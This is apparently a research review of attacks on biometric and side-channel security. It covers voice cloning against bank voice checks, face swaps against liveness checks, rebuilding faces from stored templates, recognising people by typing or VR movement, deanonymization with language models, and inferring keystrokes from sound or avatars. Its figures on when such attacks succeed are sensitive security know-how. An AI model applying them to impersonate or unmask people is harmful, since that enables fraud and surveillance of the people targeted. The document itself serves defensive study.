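
Increasing the recorded speech from 5 seconds to 15 added about 15 points, and increasing it from 15 to 30 added fewer than 5. By this measure, a person who has posted one short video is nearly as exposed as someone who has posted many.

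Background noise affected the success rate more than the length of the recording did. The success rate was 3.64% when the noise was as loud as the voice. It rose to 22.08% when the voice had ten times the power of the noise, 58.06% at a hundred times and 79.94% at a thousand times, then levelled off at around 84%. Wenger and colleagues reported that noise reduced their success rate to zero, but even their mildest noise had close to half the power of the voice. The newer systems also failed most of the time at comparable noise levels, so the two studies give little evidence that cloning has become more tolerant of noise.

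Findings conflict on whether the words in the sample matter. Wenger and colleagues found no difference based on how closely the sounds in the sample matched those in the cloned sentence. Wang and colleagues had noticeably more success on WeChat when the sample contained all the speech sounds required for the clone.

Clone quality drops quickly when the sample of speech is shorter than a few seconds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured this for three recent systems in *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025). They replaced recordings of celebrities with clones and tested how well a recognition model could still tell the speakers apart. They used the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, and which would be 50% for a model that guessed.

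| Speech available | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 26.83% | 12.82% | 5.39% | 2.05% |
| Clones, best of three systems | 27.13% | 15.81% | 8.72% | 3.17% |
| Clones, worst of three systems | 40.80% | 28.12% | 16.58% | 11.72% |

Half a second of real speech identifies a person so poorly that even a perfect clone of it would not be much use. Two seconds or more carries a good deal of identifying information, and the best systems reproduce most of it. The system that did worst with half a second did best with full recordings, so a single minimum for all voice-cloning systems would be misleading. Zhao and colleagues did not test attacks on a working authentication system, and some of their source recordings were noisy.

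A smaller study, *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It cloned 12 people's voices from one sentence, from 16 sentences and from everything each person had recorded. Every clone, including those made from one sentence, scored above the threshold the researchers had set for a speaker-verification model. Passing that threshold doesn't show how much closer the clones made from more speech came to the real voices.

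### How far the bank and WeChat results reach

The tests of the bank and WeChat used 18 volunteers, compared with thousands of speakers for the open-source checkers. The volunteers were all Chinese students in their twenties or thirties, and they recorded their samples under controlled conditions. A compromise rate of 69.45% corresponds to 12 or 13 of the 18. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 86%, and it doesn't account for differences between these students and the bank's customers.

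The clean recordings probably made the attack easier than it would be with audio from a phone call or a crowded room, but an attacker with more skill than Wang and colleagues assumed might do better.

Wang and colleagues completed a transfer through the bank's app and a withdrawal from a cash machine. They did not try to defeat the bank's other checks, such as text-message codes or monitoring for unusual behaviour, and they acknowledge that these give customers relatively strong protection overall. The results show that the voice check adds little protection against someone with a clean recording of the customer, but not that such a person could empty the account. The bank accepted the findings and asked the researchers to delay publication by six months.

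### Can people hear the difference?

In a 2021 study, listeners could often tell a cloned voice from the real speaker's. Wenger and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 200 people in the United States and asked whether both came from the same person. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same unfamiliar speaker, 50.0% correctly answered no, 32.7% were unsure and 17.3% answered yes. For two famous voices, Donald Trump's and Michelle Obama's, 79.9% answered no. People were more suspicious when the survey mentioned fake speech.

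Listeners were much less careful in conversation. In a second experiment, Wenger and colleagues interviewed 14 computer science students by video call with the cameras off. One of the two interviewers spoke only through clips of a cloned voice, made from less than five minutes of speech. All 14 students answered the cloned voice's questions, opened a website at its request and gave it their student number. The other interviewer had told ten of them beforehand that this colleague was ill. The four who had not heard this excuse said afterwards that the voice had seemed odd, but none had mentioned it during the call. Some said that having an obviously real person on the call had reassured them, and one thought that commenting on the voice would have been insulting.

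By 2025, careful listening helped much less. Wang and colleagues played 100 pairs of recordings, one real and one cloned, to each of 30 listeners aged 18 to 30, who knew that some of the voices were fake. The listeners labelled 68.17% of the best system's clones as genuine, compared with 69% of the real recordings, so they could barely tell these clones from real speech. They also judged that 67% of these clones came from the same speaker as the real recording. They labelled 35.17% of the weakest system's clones as genuine.

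These percentages may not apply to a real phone call. A warning makes listeners more suspicious, so an unprepared person might be easier to fool. A relative or close colleague knows the voice much better than the volunteers did, which could help them notice a fake. In the 2021 interviews, however, students who knew the interviewers did no better than those who didn't. Wang and colleagues report that listeners with a negative opinion of voice cloning labelled fewer clones as genuine, 53.10% compared with 64.40%, but this compares 20 people with 10, and they give no statistical test.

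Detection software did not reliably do better. Wang and colleagues tried two detectors that look for traces of synthesis in the sound. One detector's equal error rate rose from 1.13% on standard benchmarks to 46.14% on the new clones, which is close to guessing. The other's rose from 2.85% to 16.24%. A third detector looks for a watermark, an inaudible signal that some cloning tools add to their output. It was almost perfect when the matching watermark was present but useless otherwise, and an attacker can choose a tool that doesn't add one.

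### A photograph instead of a recording

All of these attacks start from a recording of the target. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues used a photograph of the victim's face instead. This can work because faces and voices vary together to some extent, for instance with age and sex, and a model trained on many speakers can learn the connection. The photograph narrows the range of likely voices, and the model infers the remaining details from the voices of people who look similar.

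A voice predicted from a photograph should be a less exact copy than one based on even a few seconds of clear speech. Two people who look alike may have different accents or habits of speech, and a photograph gives a model little information to tell them apart. But a voice-verification system accepts any voice close enough to the enrolled one, and for some people, a voice predicted from a photograph is close enough.

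## How much data do attacks on face and behavioural biometrics need?

Designers build biometric systems to recognise a person from a few examples, because few people would accept hours of enrolment. An attacker can use the same technology to identify a person from a recording of their face or typing rhythm.

Imitating a person is a separate problem from recognising them. A recogniser only has to find what sets the target apart from other people, while an imitator has to produce the whole signal, such as a moving face that responds to instructions, without leaving traces of the forgery. Some fields have little research on imitation. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of motion data from virtual-reality headsets and similar devices. Of the 62 papers that present attacks, 49 are about recognising people, and the review's five categories of risk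 do not include imitation.

### From one photograph to a live video

A face recogniser can work from one photograph of each person, and one photograph is also enough to make a fake video. In *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), researchers used a free program and a single photo to put a team member's face into an existing video. The video passed the researchers' own liveness check, which looked for blinking and natural eye movements to test whether the camera was seeing a live person. A bank's check might have done better. The video failed another test, which looks for the faint noise pattern that a particular camera's sensor leaves in its pictures.

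More demanding checks ask the user to do something unpredictable, such as turning their head or covering their mouth. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested one such check in 108 live sessions. Six volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions. In the other 72, software replaced the volunteer's face with someone else's in real time. The system combined random gestures with software that looks for traces of synthesis. It accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

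Firc and colleagues note that a single public photo can drive a real-time face swap, but their own attacks used more data than that. One of the two face-swap programs used four photos of each target. The other used models of the targets that other people had already trained and shared, so the attacker relied on data that others had collected. The researchers also chose targets of the same gender and ethnic group as the volunteer, because a mismatch tends to spoil the swap. An attacker with one photo and a poor physical match would probably do worse.

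Both error rates are rough because the researchers excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were. If many attacks timed out, the system stopped a larger share of attacks than reported. It also rejected a larger share of genuine users if many of them timed out. All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group.

The gestures made fakes easier to detect on average, but not every gesture helped. Firc and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC was 0.878 while the user held still and averaged 0.988 across the gestures. Smiling and other expressions made no clear difference on their own, and covering part of the face made one program's fakes harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 0.910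 to 0.840. That program can preserve objects in front of a face, which may explain the result. Attackers also typically took about a second longer per gesture to satisfy the check, but part of the delay was processing time and could change with different equipment.

Even the result for sitting still is better than most detectors achieve elsewhere. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested detectors on more than 500,000 high-quality fake images. Fewer than half had an AUC above 0.60, and the worst was no better than guessing. Ordinary compression or image enhancement could make them considerably worse. A service that relies only on such detectors can't assume they will recognise future fakes.

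*Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review, concludes that deepfakes rarely fool physical biometric systems but can fool online and mobile ones, especially those that use lightweight recognition models. In a presentation attack, the attacker has to show the fake to a sensor, which may detect the screen or mask. The attackers in Firc and colleagues' study instead fed the fake video to the software as if it came from a camera. Certification tests for presentation attacks do not cover this method.

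### Rebuilding a face from a stored template

An attacker may not need a photograph of the target. Face-recognition systems compare templates, which are embeddings computed from photographs. In template inversion, a model trained on other people's faces learns to turn a template back into a picture. *LBFTI* (2026) assumes that the attacker has obtained the target's template from a leaked database, an insider or an intercepted transmission, but knows nothing about the internal workings of the model that produced it. The attack still requires data about the victim, but the security of that data depends on how well an organisation guards its records, so the victim can't protect it by staying off social media.

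Success rates for these attacks are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. *LBFTI* requires the rebuilt face to pass both the system that produced the template and another system not used in training. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) tests each rebuilt face on separate recognition models, with thresholds set at the equal error rate. A bank would probably choose a stricter threshold and accept more false rejections.

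A stricter similarity threshold used to stop most of these attacks on Amazon's face-comparison service. In *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), a baseline attack using rebuilt faces succeeded in at most 0.60% of attempts at a strict threshold of 99, but an improved version succeeded in up to 63.50%. The attack exploits how the software measures similarity, so the rebuilt faces do not necessarily look like the target to a person. A human reviewer might therefore catch some fakes that the software accepts.

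Encrypting the templates doesn't solve the problem if the system still gives away how close each attempt was. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes attacks on systems that compare faces without decrypting them. Using the similarity scores that one such system released, the researchers rebuilt faces and tested them in several ways:

- Against the same photograph and the same recognition model, between 99% and 100% of the rebuilt faces passed.
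- Against a different photograph of the same person, with the same model, between 77.6% and 99.3% passed.
- In the hardest tests, with a different photograph and a different model, between 24.6% and 80% passed.

The easiest of these conditions applies to an attacker trying to enter the account that the template belongs to. The hardest is closer to that of an attacker who uses the rebuilt face to enter the victim's accounts elsewhere. The researchers also tried an attack that used only the system's accept-or-reject decisions.

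Protection can work much better against an attacker who has a stolen template and gets no answers from the system. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) tested a method that transforms each template before storing it, and tried to recover the original from a single transformed template. At the stricter matching threshold, 0.83% of attempts succeeded when one of the method's settings was five, and none succeeded at lower values. This result and the near-perfect rates above concern different protection methods as well as different attackers, so they don't show which method is safer.

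### Typing rhythm

People differ in how long they hold each key and how quickly they move to the next, and a recogniser can use these timings to tell typists apart. In *TypeNet*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) trained one neural network on the typing of 68,000 desktop keyboard users and another on the typing of 30,000 touchscreen users, then tested both on people who were not in the training data.

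TypeNet turns each passage of typing into an embedding, so it can enrol new people without retraining. In the main test, each person enrolled by typing five passages of 50 keystrokes, or 250 keystrokes in all. Some earlier methods needed more than 10,000. With 1,000 new people, the equal error rate was 2.2% on desktop keyboards and 9.2% on touchscreens. With only one passage per person, the rates rose to 5.4% and 12.6%. Raising the number of people in the test, to as many as 100,000 on desktop keyboards, changed the error rate by less than 2.5 percentage points.

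Those figures describe verification, which checks whether a typist is who they claim to be. Identifying an unknown typist from a large group is harder because each additional candidate is another chance of a false match. Acien and colleagues tested identification with 1,000 candidates and ten enrolment passages from each. TypeNet's first choice was right 67.4% of the time on desktop keyboards and 25.5% of the time on touchscreens. With ten passages of 50 keystrokes, the desktop equal error rate was 1.6%, and a false acceptance rate of 1.6% across the 999 other people gives about 16 wrong matches. On desktop keyboards, the right person was nearly always among TypeNet's top 50 candidates. Knowing which country the typist was in raised the accuracy of its first choice to 84.0%.

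TypeNet did much worse on types of device it hadn't been trained on. The desktop network's error rate was 13.7% on touchscreen typing, and the touchscreen network's was 21.4% on desktop typing. Even on the same type of keyboard, results depended on how the researchers had collected the data. The desktop network had an error rate of 7.6% on one outside collection of free typing but 26.8% on another, which recorded people's everyday computer use over two and a half years. Using more typing from each person in that collection reduced the error rate only to 17.2%.

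Typing rhythm also changes over time. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared four recognition methods on recordings of 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords every week for eight weeks. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% when enrolment and testing took place in the same week, and from 25.5% to 37.1% when they were seven weeks apart. Every method became less accurate, by an average of about 1.7 percentage points a week.

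These error rates are far above TypeNet's 2.2%, even for the same week. A network modelled on TypeNet did worst of the four, but it learned from only about 51 people at a time, the passwords were 6 to 12 characters long, and Parkinson and colleagues did not tune it for accuracy. An attacker with a large pretrained model and longer samples would probably do better, but old samples would still be less useful than fresh ones.

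The evidence on imitating someone's typing is limited. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* (2022), researchers generated artificial typing for one target. A separate recognition model matched the target's real typing to the fakes about as well as it matched the fakes to each other, and the researchers concluded that the model could not distinguish real from fake. This shows that imitation is possible, but with only one target, the study could not measure how success varies between people.

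### Movement in virtual reality

A virtual-reality headset and its two hand controllers record the user's movements many times a second. Other people in the same virtual space can often see those movements even when the user's name and appearance are false.

Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, studied 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. The players had uploaded recordings to a public leaderboard to prove their scores, so anyone on the site could obtain reference samples. The researchers trained a model on five minutes of movement from each player, then tried to identify the players from other sessions, almost always recorded on a different day.

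| Movement available | 2 s | 10 s | 60 s | 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players correctly identified | 48.45% | 73.20% | 92.78% | 94.33% |

Height and arm length account for some of this. Nair and colleagues estimate that a few such measurements are enough to tell about 4,000 people apart, but the model had to use patterns of movement to distinguish more than 50,000. The model identified players with at least 100 recordings over 99.5% of the time, although it was trained on no more data from them than from others. Nair and colleagues think practice makes people's movements more consistent. In terms of the earlier worked example, an experienced player's movements are less noisy, so fewer samples are enough.

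Adding a player to this system requires retraining part of it. In *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023), Rack, Kobs and colleagues avoided this by training a model to produce embeddings of movement, much as TypeNet does for typing. They trained it on 27 people playing an adventure game and tested it on 27 others, using one session for enrolment and another for identification. With less than about 20 minutes of enrolment data per person, the pretrained model was more accurate than a conventional model trained on the test group. The two were about equally accurate with 20 to 30 minutes, and the conventional model was more accurate with more data than that.

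Rack and colleagues also tested the approach on 41 people throwing a virtual ball while wearing three kinds of headset. Each person supplied only ten three-second throws per headset for enrolment. With data from all the headsets combined, the pretrained model beat the conventional one by 12 percentage points. It worked best on a headset similar to the one used to collect its training data. Neither this study nor Nair and colleagues' shows that a system can both identify tens of thousands of people and add new ones without retraining.

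Less repetitive activities and longer delays make recognition harder. In *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) followed 183 people through weekly virtual classes that consisted largely of group discussion. A model trained on other parts of the same session identified 71.70% of them from five minutes of movement. This fell to 49.18% when the model was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two. Using about 25 minutes from each of two later sessions raised accuracy to 77.60%.

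Nair and colleagues reported much higher accuracy with 300 times as many people, but their players all made similar movements, and their model also had information about each block. Differences in group size make other comparisons misleading too. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that guessing would be right 50% of the time with two people, but about 0.0018% of the time with 55,000.

Neither this review nor these experiments include comparable results for imitation. Rack and colleagues tested only whether a model could recognise the people who made the movements. They suggest that someone could fake a movement if a system always asked for the same one, and they describe impersonation through realistic avatars as a growing danger.

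### Walking past a Wi-Fi sensor

A person walking through a room disturbs the Wi-Fi signals in a way that depends partly on their build and gait. A sensor can detect this without a camera or a device on the person. According to *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (2026), many studies have used this method to identify people accurately when one person walks alone in a controlled setting. The paper reports that cheap sensors could not reliably identify individuals when several people moved at once and their effects on the signal overlapped.

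*WhoFi* (2025) describes a deep-learning system for recognising people from Wi-Fi signals and notes an earlier few-shot method. Much of the earlier work used private datasets, which makes the results difficult to reproduce or compare, so *WhoFi* used a public one. There is still no good basis for estimating in general how many walks a system needs from each person, or how much accuracy falls in another building or several weeks later. Success on a public benchmark does not answer those questions, because furniture and the position of the sensor also affect the signal. These studies also do not show whether one person can imitate another's effect on the signal.

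### Linking texts to their authors

Large language models have made it much easier to identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used such models to link pseudonymous accounts to real identities or other accounts. The models used biographical details and interests as well as writing style, so the results show how much a person's posts reveal overall, rather than how much style reveals on its own.

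The researchers report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of the people sought whom it correctly identifies. An attacker can raise precision by making no identification in doubtful cases, but this lowers recall.

In one test, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. At 99% precision, their method found 45.1% of them, while an older method adapted from well-known work on film ratings found 0.1%. At 90% precision, recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew, from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000.

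The method needed no training on the individual, but it needed enough text. In a test on Reddit, the researchers split each person's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them using only the films and opinions mentioned. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. In another test, they compared active users' general Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap. At 99% precision, they correctly matched about a third of 5,000 users from a pool of 10,000 candidates.

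These tests probably overstate how many people an attacker could identify. The Hacker News users had openly linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before testing. People who want to stay anonymous are likely to reveal less. Every person sought in the three tests also had a true match among the candidates, which an attacker could not count on. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong identifications should carry over to real attacks better than recall.

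They also ran a more realistic test on published interviews with scientists, from which the publisher had removed some identifying details. The system proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and two wrong, but could not fully confirm these judgments.

A language model can write in a particular person's style. Lermen and colleagues did not test imitation, so their results don't show how much of the person's writing a model would need to fool an authorship check or someone who knows the person.

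### Recognising and imitating compared

The table brings together the amounts of data that researchers used. They are not minimums, and the success rates behind them vary widely.

| Trait | Data used to recognise a new person | Can the system add people without retraining? | Data used to imitate a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | One photograph | Yes | One photograph against a simple blink check; four photographs or a ready-made model against random gestures, where 2 of 72 attacks passed |
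| Voice | About 20 seconds of speech for one commercial service | Yes | One utterance of under 15 seconds |
| Typing rhythm | 250 keystrokes | Yes | No good evidence on the amount |
| Movement in virtual reality | Five minutes, with 55,541 people | Partial retraining at that scale; none in a test with 27 people | No good evidence |
| Gait, from Wi-Fi | No reliable general figure | Few-shot methods exist | No good evidence |
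| Writing | A history of posts, plus a profile or another account to match | Yes | No good evidence |

For faces and voices, the same small sample can serve both purposes, probably because people make synthetic faces and voices for entertainment and business, and attackers can use the results. There is much less demand for artificial typing rhythms, so the lack of successful attacks may reflect a lack of effort. The gaps in the last column are therefore not evidence that imitation requires a lot of data.

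How much data an imitator needs also depends on how strict the check is. In Parkinson and colleagues' study, the best equal error rate after seven weeks was 25.5%, which means about one in four attempts by a different person would succeed without any imitation. An attacker facing that check may need no recording of the victim's typing. At TypeNet's equal error rate of 2.2%, only about one in 45 attempts would succeed without imitation, so learning to copy the victim would help the attacker much more.

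## Can keystrokes be inferred without labelled typing from the victim?

Keystroke inference means working out what a person typed from a side channel such as the sound of the keys, the timing of the presses or the movement of the hands. It does not strictly require labelled typing from the victim. An early attack on keyboard sounds, published in 2004, needed this data, but another published in 2005 did not.

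The earlier attack, in Asonov and Agrawal's *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004), relied on slight differences between the clicks of keys that sound alike to the human ear. They trained a neural network on 100 labelled clicks of each of 30 keys, and it recognised about 80% of keystrokes when the same person typed on the same keyboard. On another keyboard of the same model, accuracy fell to about 25%, and the right key was among the network's top four guesses only about half the time. Accuracy also fell when a different person typed.

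Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar (2005), in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*, pointed out that labels matching each sound to a key would be hard to get in practice. An attacker could get them by filming the keyboard, but would then rarely need the audio.

### English in place of labels

Zhuang and colleagues started with a recording of a person typing English for about ten minutes, but no record of what the person typed. They grouped keystrokes that sounded alike. If a key made exactly the same sound every time, each group would stand for one key, and the text could be recovered like a substitution cipher, in which each letter always stands for the same other letter. Codebreakers solve such ciphers using the fact that some letters and combinations are much more common than others. But a key's sound varies, so one group can contain several keys. The researchers therefore used a statistical model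 of which letters tend to follow which to find the most likely text.

This first pass got slightly over 60% of characters right. Correcting the spelling and grammar raised that to over 70%, which made the text quite readable. The researchers then treated the words that had needed little correction as labelled data and trained a new recogniser on them, an early case of training a model on its own predictions. After three rounds, the recogniser identified up to 92% of characters by sound alone. A final language check raised the best result to 96%.

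The finished recogniser no longer depended on English, so it also worked on random passwords, identifying about 90% of keys correctly. If errors are independent, its first guess is right about 59% of the time for a five-letter password (0.9⁵) and about 35% for a ten-letter one (0.9¹⁰). By also trying alternatives for the doubtful keys, Zhuang and colleagues found 90% of random five-letter passwords in fewer than 20 guesses, out of nearly 12 million possibilities, and 80% of ten-letter passwords in fewer than 75.

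Their attack needed almost as much data from the victim as the 2004 one. One of their recordings lasted about 12 minutes and contained some 2,500 keystrokes, compared with the 3,000 labelled clicks in the earlier study. The recogniser also worked only for the person, keyboard and recording conditions it was trained on, so an attacker would need a new recording for every victim.

### Typing data from other people

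The 2018 attack on PINs did not need that repetition. Liu and colleagues found that their general model of typing gained little from the victim's own data. Even observing the same person enter the same PIN several times improved the success rate by only about 2%.

The distance between keys affects nearly all practised typists in a similar way, which helps the model transfer. The comparison of rhythms also ignores overall speed, so a slow typist and a fast one can produce the same pattern.

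But many PINs have similar rhythms, so an attacker can't tell them apart by timing alone. Liu and colleagues divided six-digit PINs into five levels, according to how many others had a similar rhythm. The hardest level contains 90% of all six-digit PINs, and for these the attack did about ten times better than random guessing. Three random guesses succeed about three times in a million if all PINs are equally likely, so a tenfold improvement raises the chance to only about three in 100,000. The attack did much better when the attacker already knew part of the PIN. With two digits known, three guesses were enough for 34.9% of PINs in the easiest level.

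However, the researchers estimated that an attacker would get into one of every 83 accounts tried on a payment platform that allows three attempts per account. Most of the accounts broken into would presumably have PINs from the easier levels.

Typing on a full keyboard has proved harder to infer from other people's data. Yang, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023), in *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?*, studied people who typed on a real keyboard while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The headset tracks the wearer's hands and reproduces their movements on an avatar, the figure other users see. Those movements partly reveal which keys the wearer is pressing.

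The researchers trained a model on labelled typing from 14 people, tested it on a fifteenth, and repeated this until each of the 15 had been the test subject. The character error rate averaged about 50%. This rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the recovered text, divided by the length of the original. The researchers also used a plagiarism detector to estimate how much of the meaning survived. It found no similarity for 13 of the 15 people, and 25.3% and 59.3% for the other two. These are best-case results, because the researchers gave the model the exact time of each keystroke.

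Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in how people type, which also allow a recogniser to identify someone by typing rhythm. But their training set covered only 14 people, whereas the voice-cloning model that Baidu's researchers built in 2018 had learned from 2,484 speakers. Character error rates ranged from 14.3% to 91.0%, perhaps because a few people happened to type like someone in the training set. The experiment shows that data from 14 typists is not enough for most targets. A much larger training set might do better, but the study did not test one.

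### Guessing the labels from the target's own typing

Yang and colleagues' main attack used unlabelled typing from the target. It first used general knowledge of how people type to guess roughly when the target pressed a key, with which finger and where. As in 2005, the regularities of English then helped to turn the guesses into letters, and the researchers trained models on the results. The attacker needed to know only that the target was typing in English, not the layout of the keyboard.

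The group had used a similar approach earlier in 2023 on video of people's real hands. That method mostly failed on the headset data because tracked hand positions are much less accurate than video. The table compares the four approaches on the same 15 people, with averages calculated from the individual results.

| Approach | Average character error rate | People whose recovered text had no measurable similarity |
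|---|---|---|
| Labelled typing from 14 other people | 49.8% | 13 of 15 |
| Method from the earlier video study | 28.0% | 8 of 15 |
| Rough guesses about the target's typing, with no model trained on them | 26.4% | 7 of 15 |
| Models trained on those guesses | 8.7% | None |

Training on the guesses removed about two-thirds of their errors. This works because correct guesses follow a consistent pattern that a model can learn, while many of the mistakes are haphazard.

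For 13 of the 15 people, the attack recognised between 86% and 98% of keys. It did worst on two people whose hands the headset tracked poorly. One of them kept all their fingers at about the same height while typing, which made it hard to tell when a finger had pressed a key. For the other, the model trained on 14 other people got 33.9% of words wrong, compared with 44.6% for the model that used the target's own data, which suggests that cleaner data from other people can be more useful when the target's own data is bad enough.

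The attacker also needed a good enough view of the avatar. In a test on one person, Yang and colleagues got between 59% and 78% of the words wrong with a single flat view. Adding a second view from another angle reduced this to about 20%.

This kind of attack still has to train new models for each victim. The researchers did so for every typing session, and processing a 19-minute session of about 500 words took 423 minutes on their server. For one participant, the character error rate rose only slightly with a shorter text, from 4.7% with 501 words to 5.4% with 262. The same participant's results were similar on three keyboards, but the researchers trained a new model each time, so this doesn't show that a model trained on one keyboard would work on another.

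Guessing labels in this way requires a fair amount of ordinary text. The participants typed emails, scientific abstracts and patents, and even in a test that included numbers, digits made up only 1.2% of the keystrokes. If the target types only a password, the method has too little to learn from, and the attacker needs a model that already works on people and equipment not in its training data.

### Unfamiliar keyboards and unfamiliar people

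In *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a model for keyboard sounds. They recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards, in quiet and noisy places and over internet calls. They trained models on labelled typing from some of the keyboards and tested them on others. The models needed only the target's recording to be decoded, so this is zero-shot use without a reference sample.

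Four standard models recognised between 88.5% and 95.3% of keystrokes on keyboards from the training data, but only 47.9% to 58.1% on new ones. The researchers traced this domain shift to the way the sound of a key mixes with the sound of the whole keyboard. The case, the switches and the position of the microphone affect every recording. A model trained in the usual way learns these effects along with the differences between keys, so it makes more errors on other keyboards. Combining a model that analyses the sound directly with one that analyses a picture of its frequencies raised accuracy on new keyboards to only 66.2% at best, because both had learned the same irrelevant features.

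The paper's own system, also called DECKER, fell from 98.9% accuracy to 81.3% on new keyboards. It filters out part of each keyboard's characteristic sound, and its training penalises it for retaining any other information about which keyboard was recorded. Without the filter, accuracy on new keyboards was 63.7%. Some of this information remains, since a simple classifier could identify the keyboard from DECKER's embeddings 21.7% of the time, compared with less than 3% for guessing among 37 keyboards.

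DECKER also trains on synthetic data, made by randomly altering real recordings to imitate keyboards that were never recorded. These alterations raised accuracy on new keyboards by about 6 percentage points, from 75.2%. Such synthetic data reduces the number of real keyboards an attacker has to record, but the recordings still need labels before they are altered.

The conference paper gives detailed figures only for new keyboards, which are a different problem from new typists. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Maurya, 2026), a master's thesis based on the same recordings, adds results for new typists and new surroundings. The table compares DECKER with the best of the four standard models.

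| What was new in the test | Standard model, familiar | Standard model, new | DECKER, familiar | DECKER, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 95.3% | 58.1% | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Person | 94.8% | 60.4% | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| Surroundings (trained in quieter places, tested in cafés and outdoors) | 93.9% | 55.1% | 98.1% | 78.9% |

The first two rows are so similar that they may partly measure the same thing. Neither the paper nor the thesis states whether the people in the new-keyboard test were also new, or whether the keyboards in the new-person test were also new. With 53 people and 37 keyboards, many keyboards can have had only one or two users, so setting aside a keyboard would often set aside its user too. The figures therefore don't show how much of the loss comes from the keyboard and how much from the typist.

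In other experiments, Maurya tested other models on new people using new keyboards. The best model was right 61.73% of the time on ordinary recordings and 50.91% on recordings of internet calls. Maurya did not include DECKER in that comparison, so its accuracy when both the person and the keyboard are new is unknown.

DECKER recognised 82.7% of a new person's keystrokes from sound, while the headset model, which used hand movement and was trained on 14 people, got about half the characters wrong. Sound may transfer between people much better because it depends heavily on the machine, whereas a finger's path depends heavily on the typist. But DECKER also had more people to learn from and used a method designed to work on new people, so the two studies can't settle whether sound transfers better.

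The task in the 2026 experiments was probably easier than a real attack because everyone typed the same paragraph and the clips of neighbouring keystrokes sometimes overlapped. A model could therefore have used the familiar order of letters as well as the sound of each key.

The researchers also supplied each keystroke as a separate clip, using a log of when the person pressed the keys. An eavesdropper would have to find the keystrokes in a continuous recording. When Maurya and colleagues shifted the clips at random by up to 30 milliseconds, accuracy on new keyboards fell from 81.3% to 69.6%. Adding five false keystrokes per hundred real ones reduced it to 71.2%.

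Maurya also built a separate model for continuous recordings of calls. In the thesis's main comparison, its character error rate was 16.4% on familiar keyboards and call channels and 27.5% on new ones. Elsewhere, the thesis gives 16.4% as the rate for new people and keyboards. Until someone resolves this contradiction, 27.5% is the safer figure to use.

### What language models add

A recogniser that gets four keys in five right produces text full of mistakes, but a language model can correct many of them. The reasoning is the same as in the 2005 attack:

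probability of a text given the sound ∝ probability of the sound given the text × probability of the text

The recogniser estimates the first term on the right and the language model estimates the second. Suppose the victim types H after a T, but the sound favours J over H by three to two. If H follows T a hundred times as often as J does in English, the combined odds favour H by about 67 to one. In a random password, H and J are equally likely to follow T, so the second term makes no difference and the combined odds still favour J, the wrong key.

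Maurya and colleagues tested this on sentences typed on new keyboards. They restricted the language model to the keys that DECKER ranked most likely. The thesis reports that the right key was among DECKER's top five 95.7% of the time, so the language model could usually select it.

| Correction | Characters right | Sentences recovered without any error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | 86.9% | 58.7% |
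| GPT-4, from 2023 | 93.2% | 72.8% |

In the first row, the 42.6% of sentences that DECKER got completely right is surprisingly high for a character accuracy of 81.3%. If it made mistakes independently on 18.7% of characters, it would get a 40-character sentence completely right only about once in 4,000 tries. It must have made nearly all of its mistakes in the remaining sentences, where about one character in three would be wrong. Some people's typing, or the typing on some keyboards, may have been very easy to infer and others' hard. The average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the risk to any one person, and neither the paper nor the thesis breaks the results down by keyboard.

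The gains from GPT-2 and GPT-4 may also be larger than they would be on private messages. The set paragraph includes stock typing exercises, such as the sentence about the quick brown fox, which appear very often in language models' training data. But language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and a current one might correct ordinary writing better.

Language models raised the share of passwords recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points when the passwords were of the kind people invent, 8 to 14 characters long with common substitutions such as digits for letters. For random passwords, the gain was at most 2 to 3 points.

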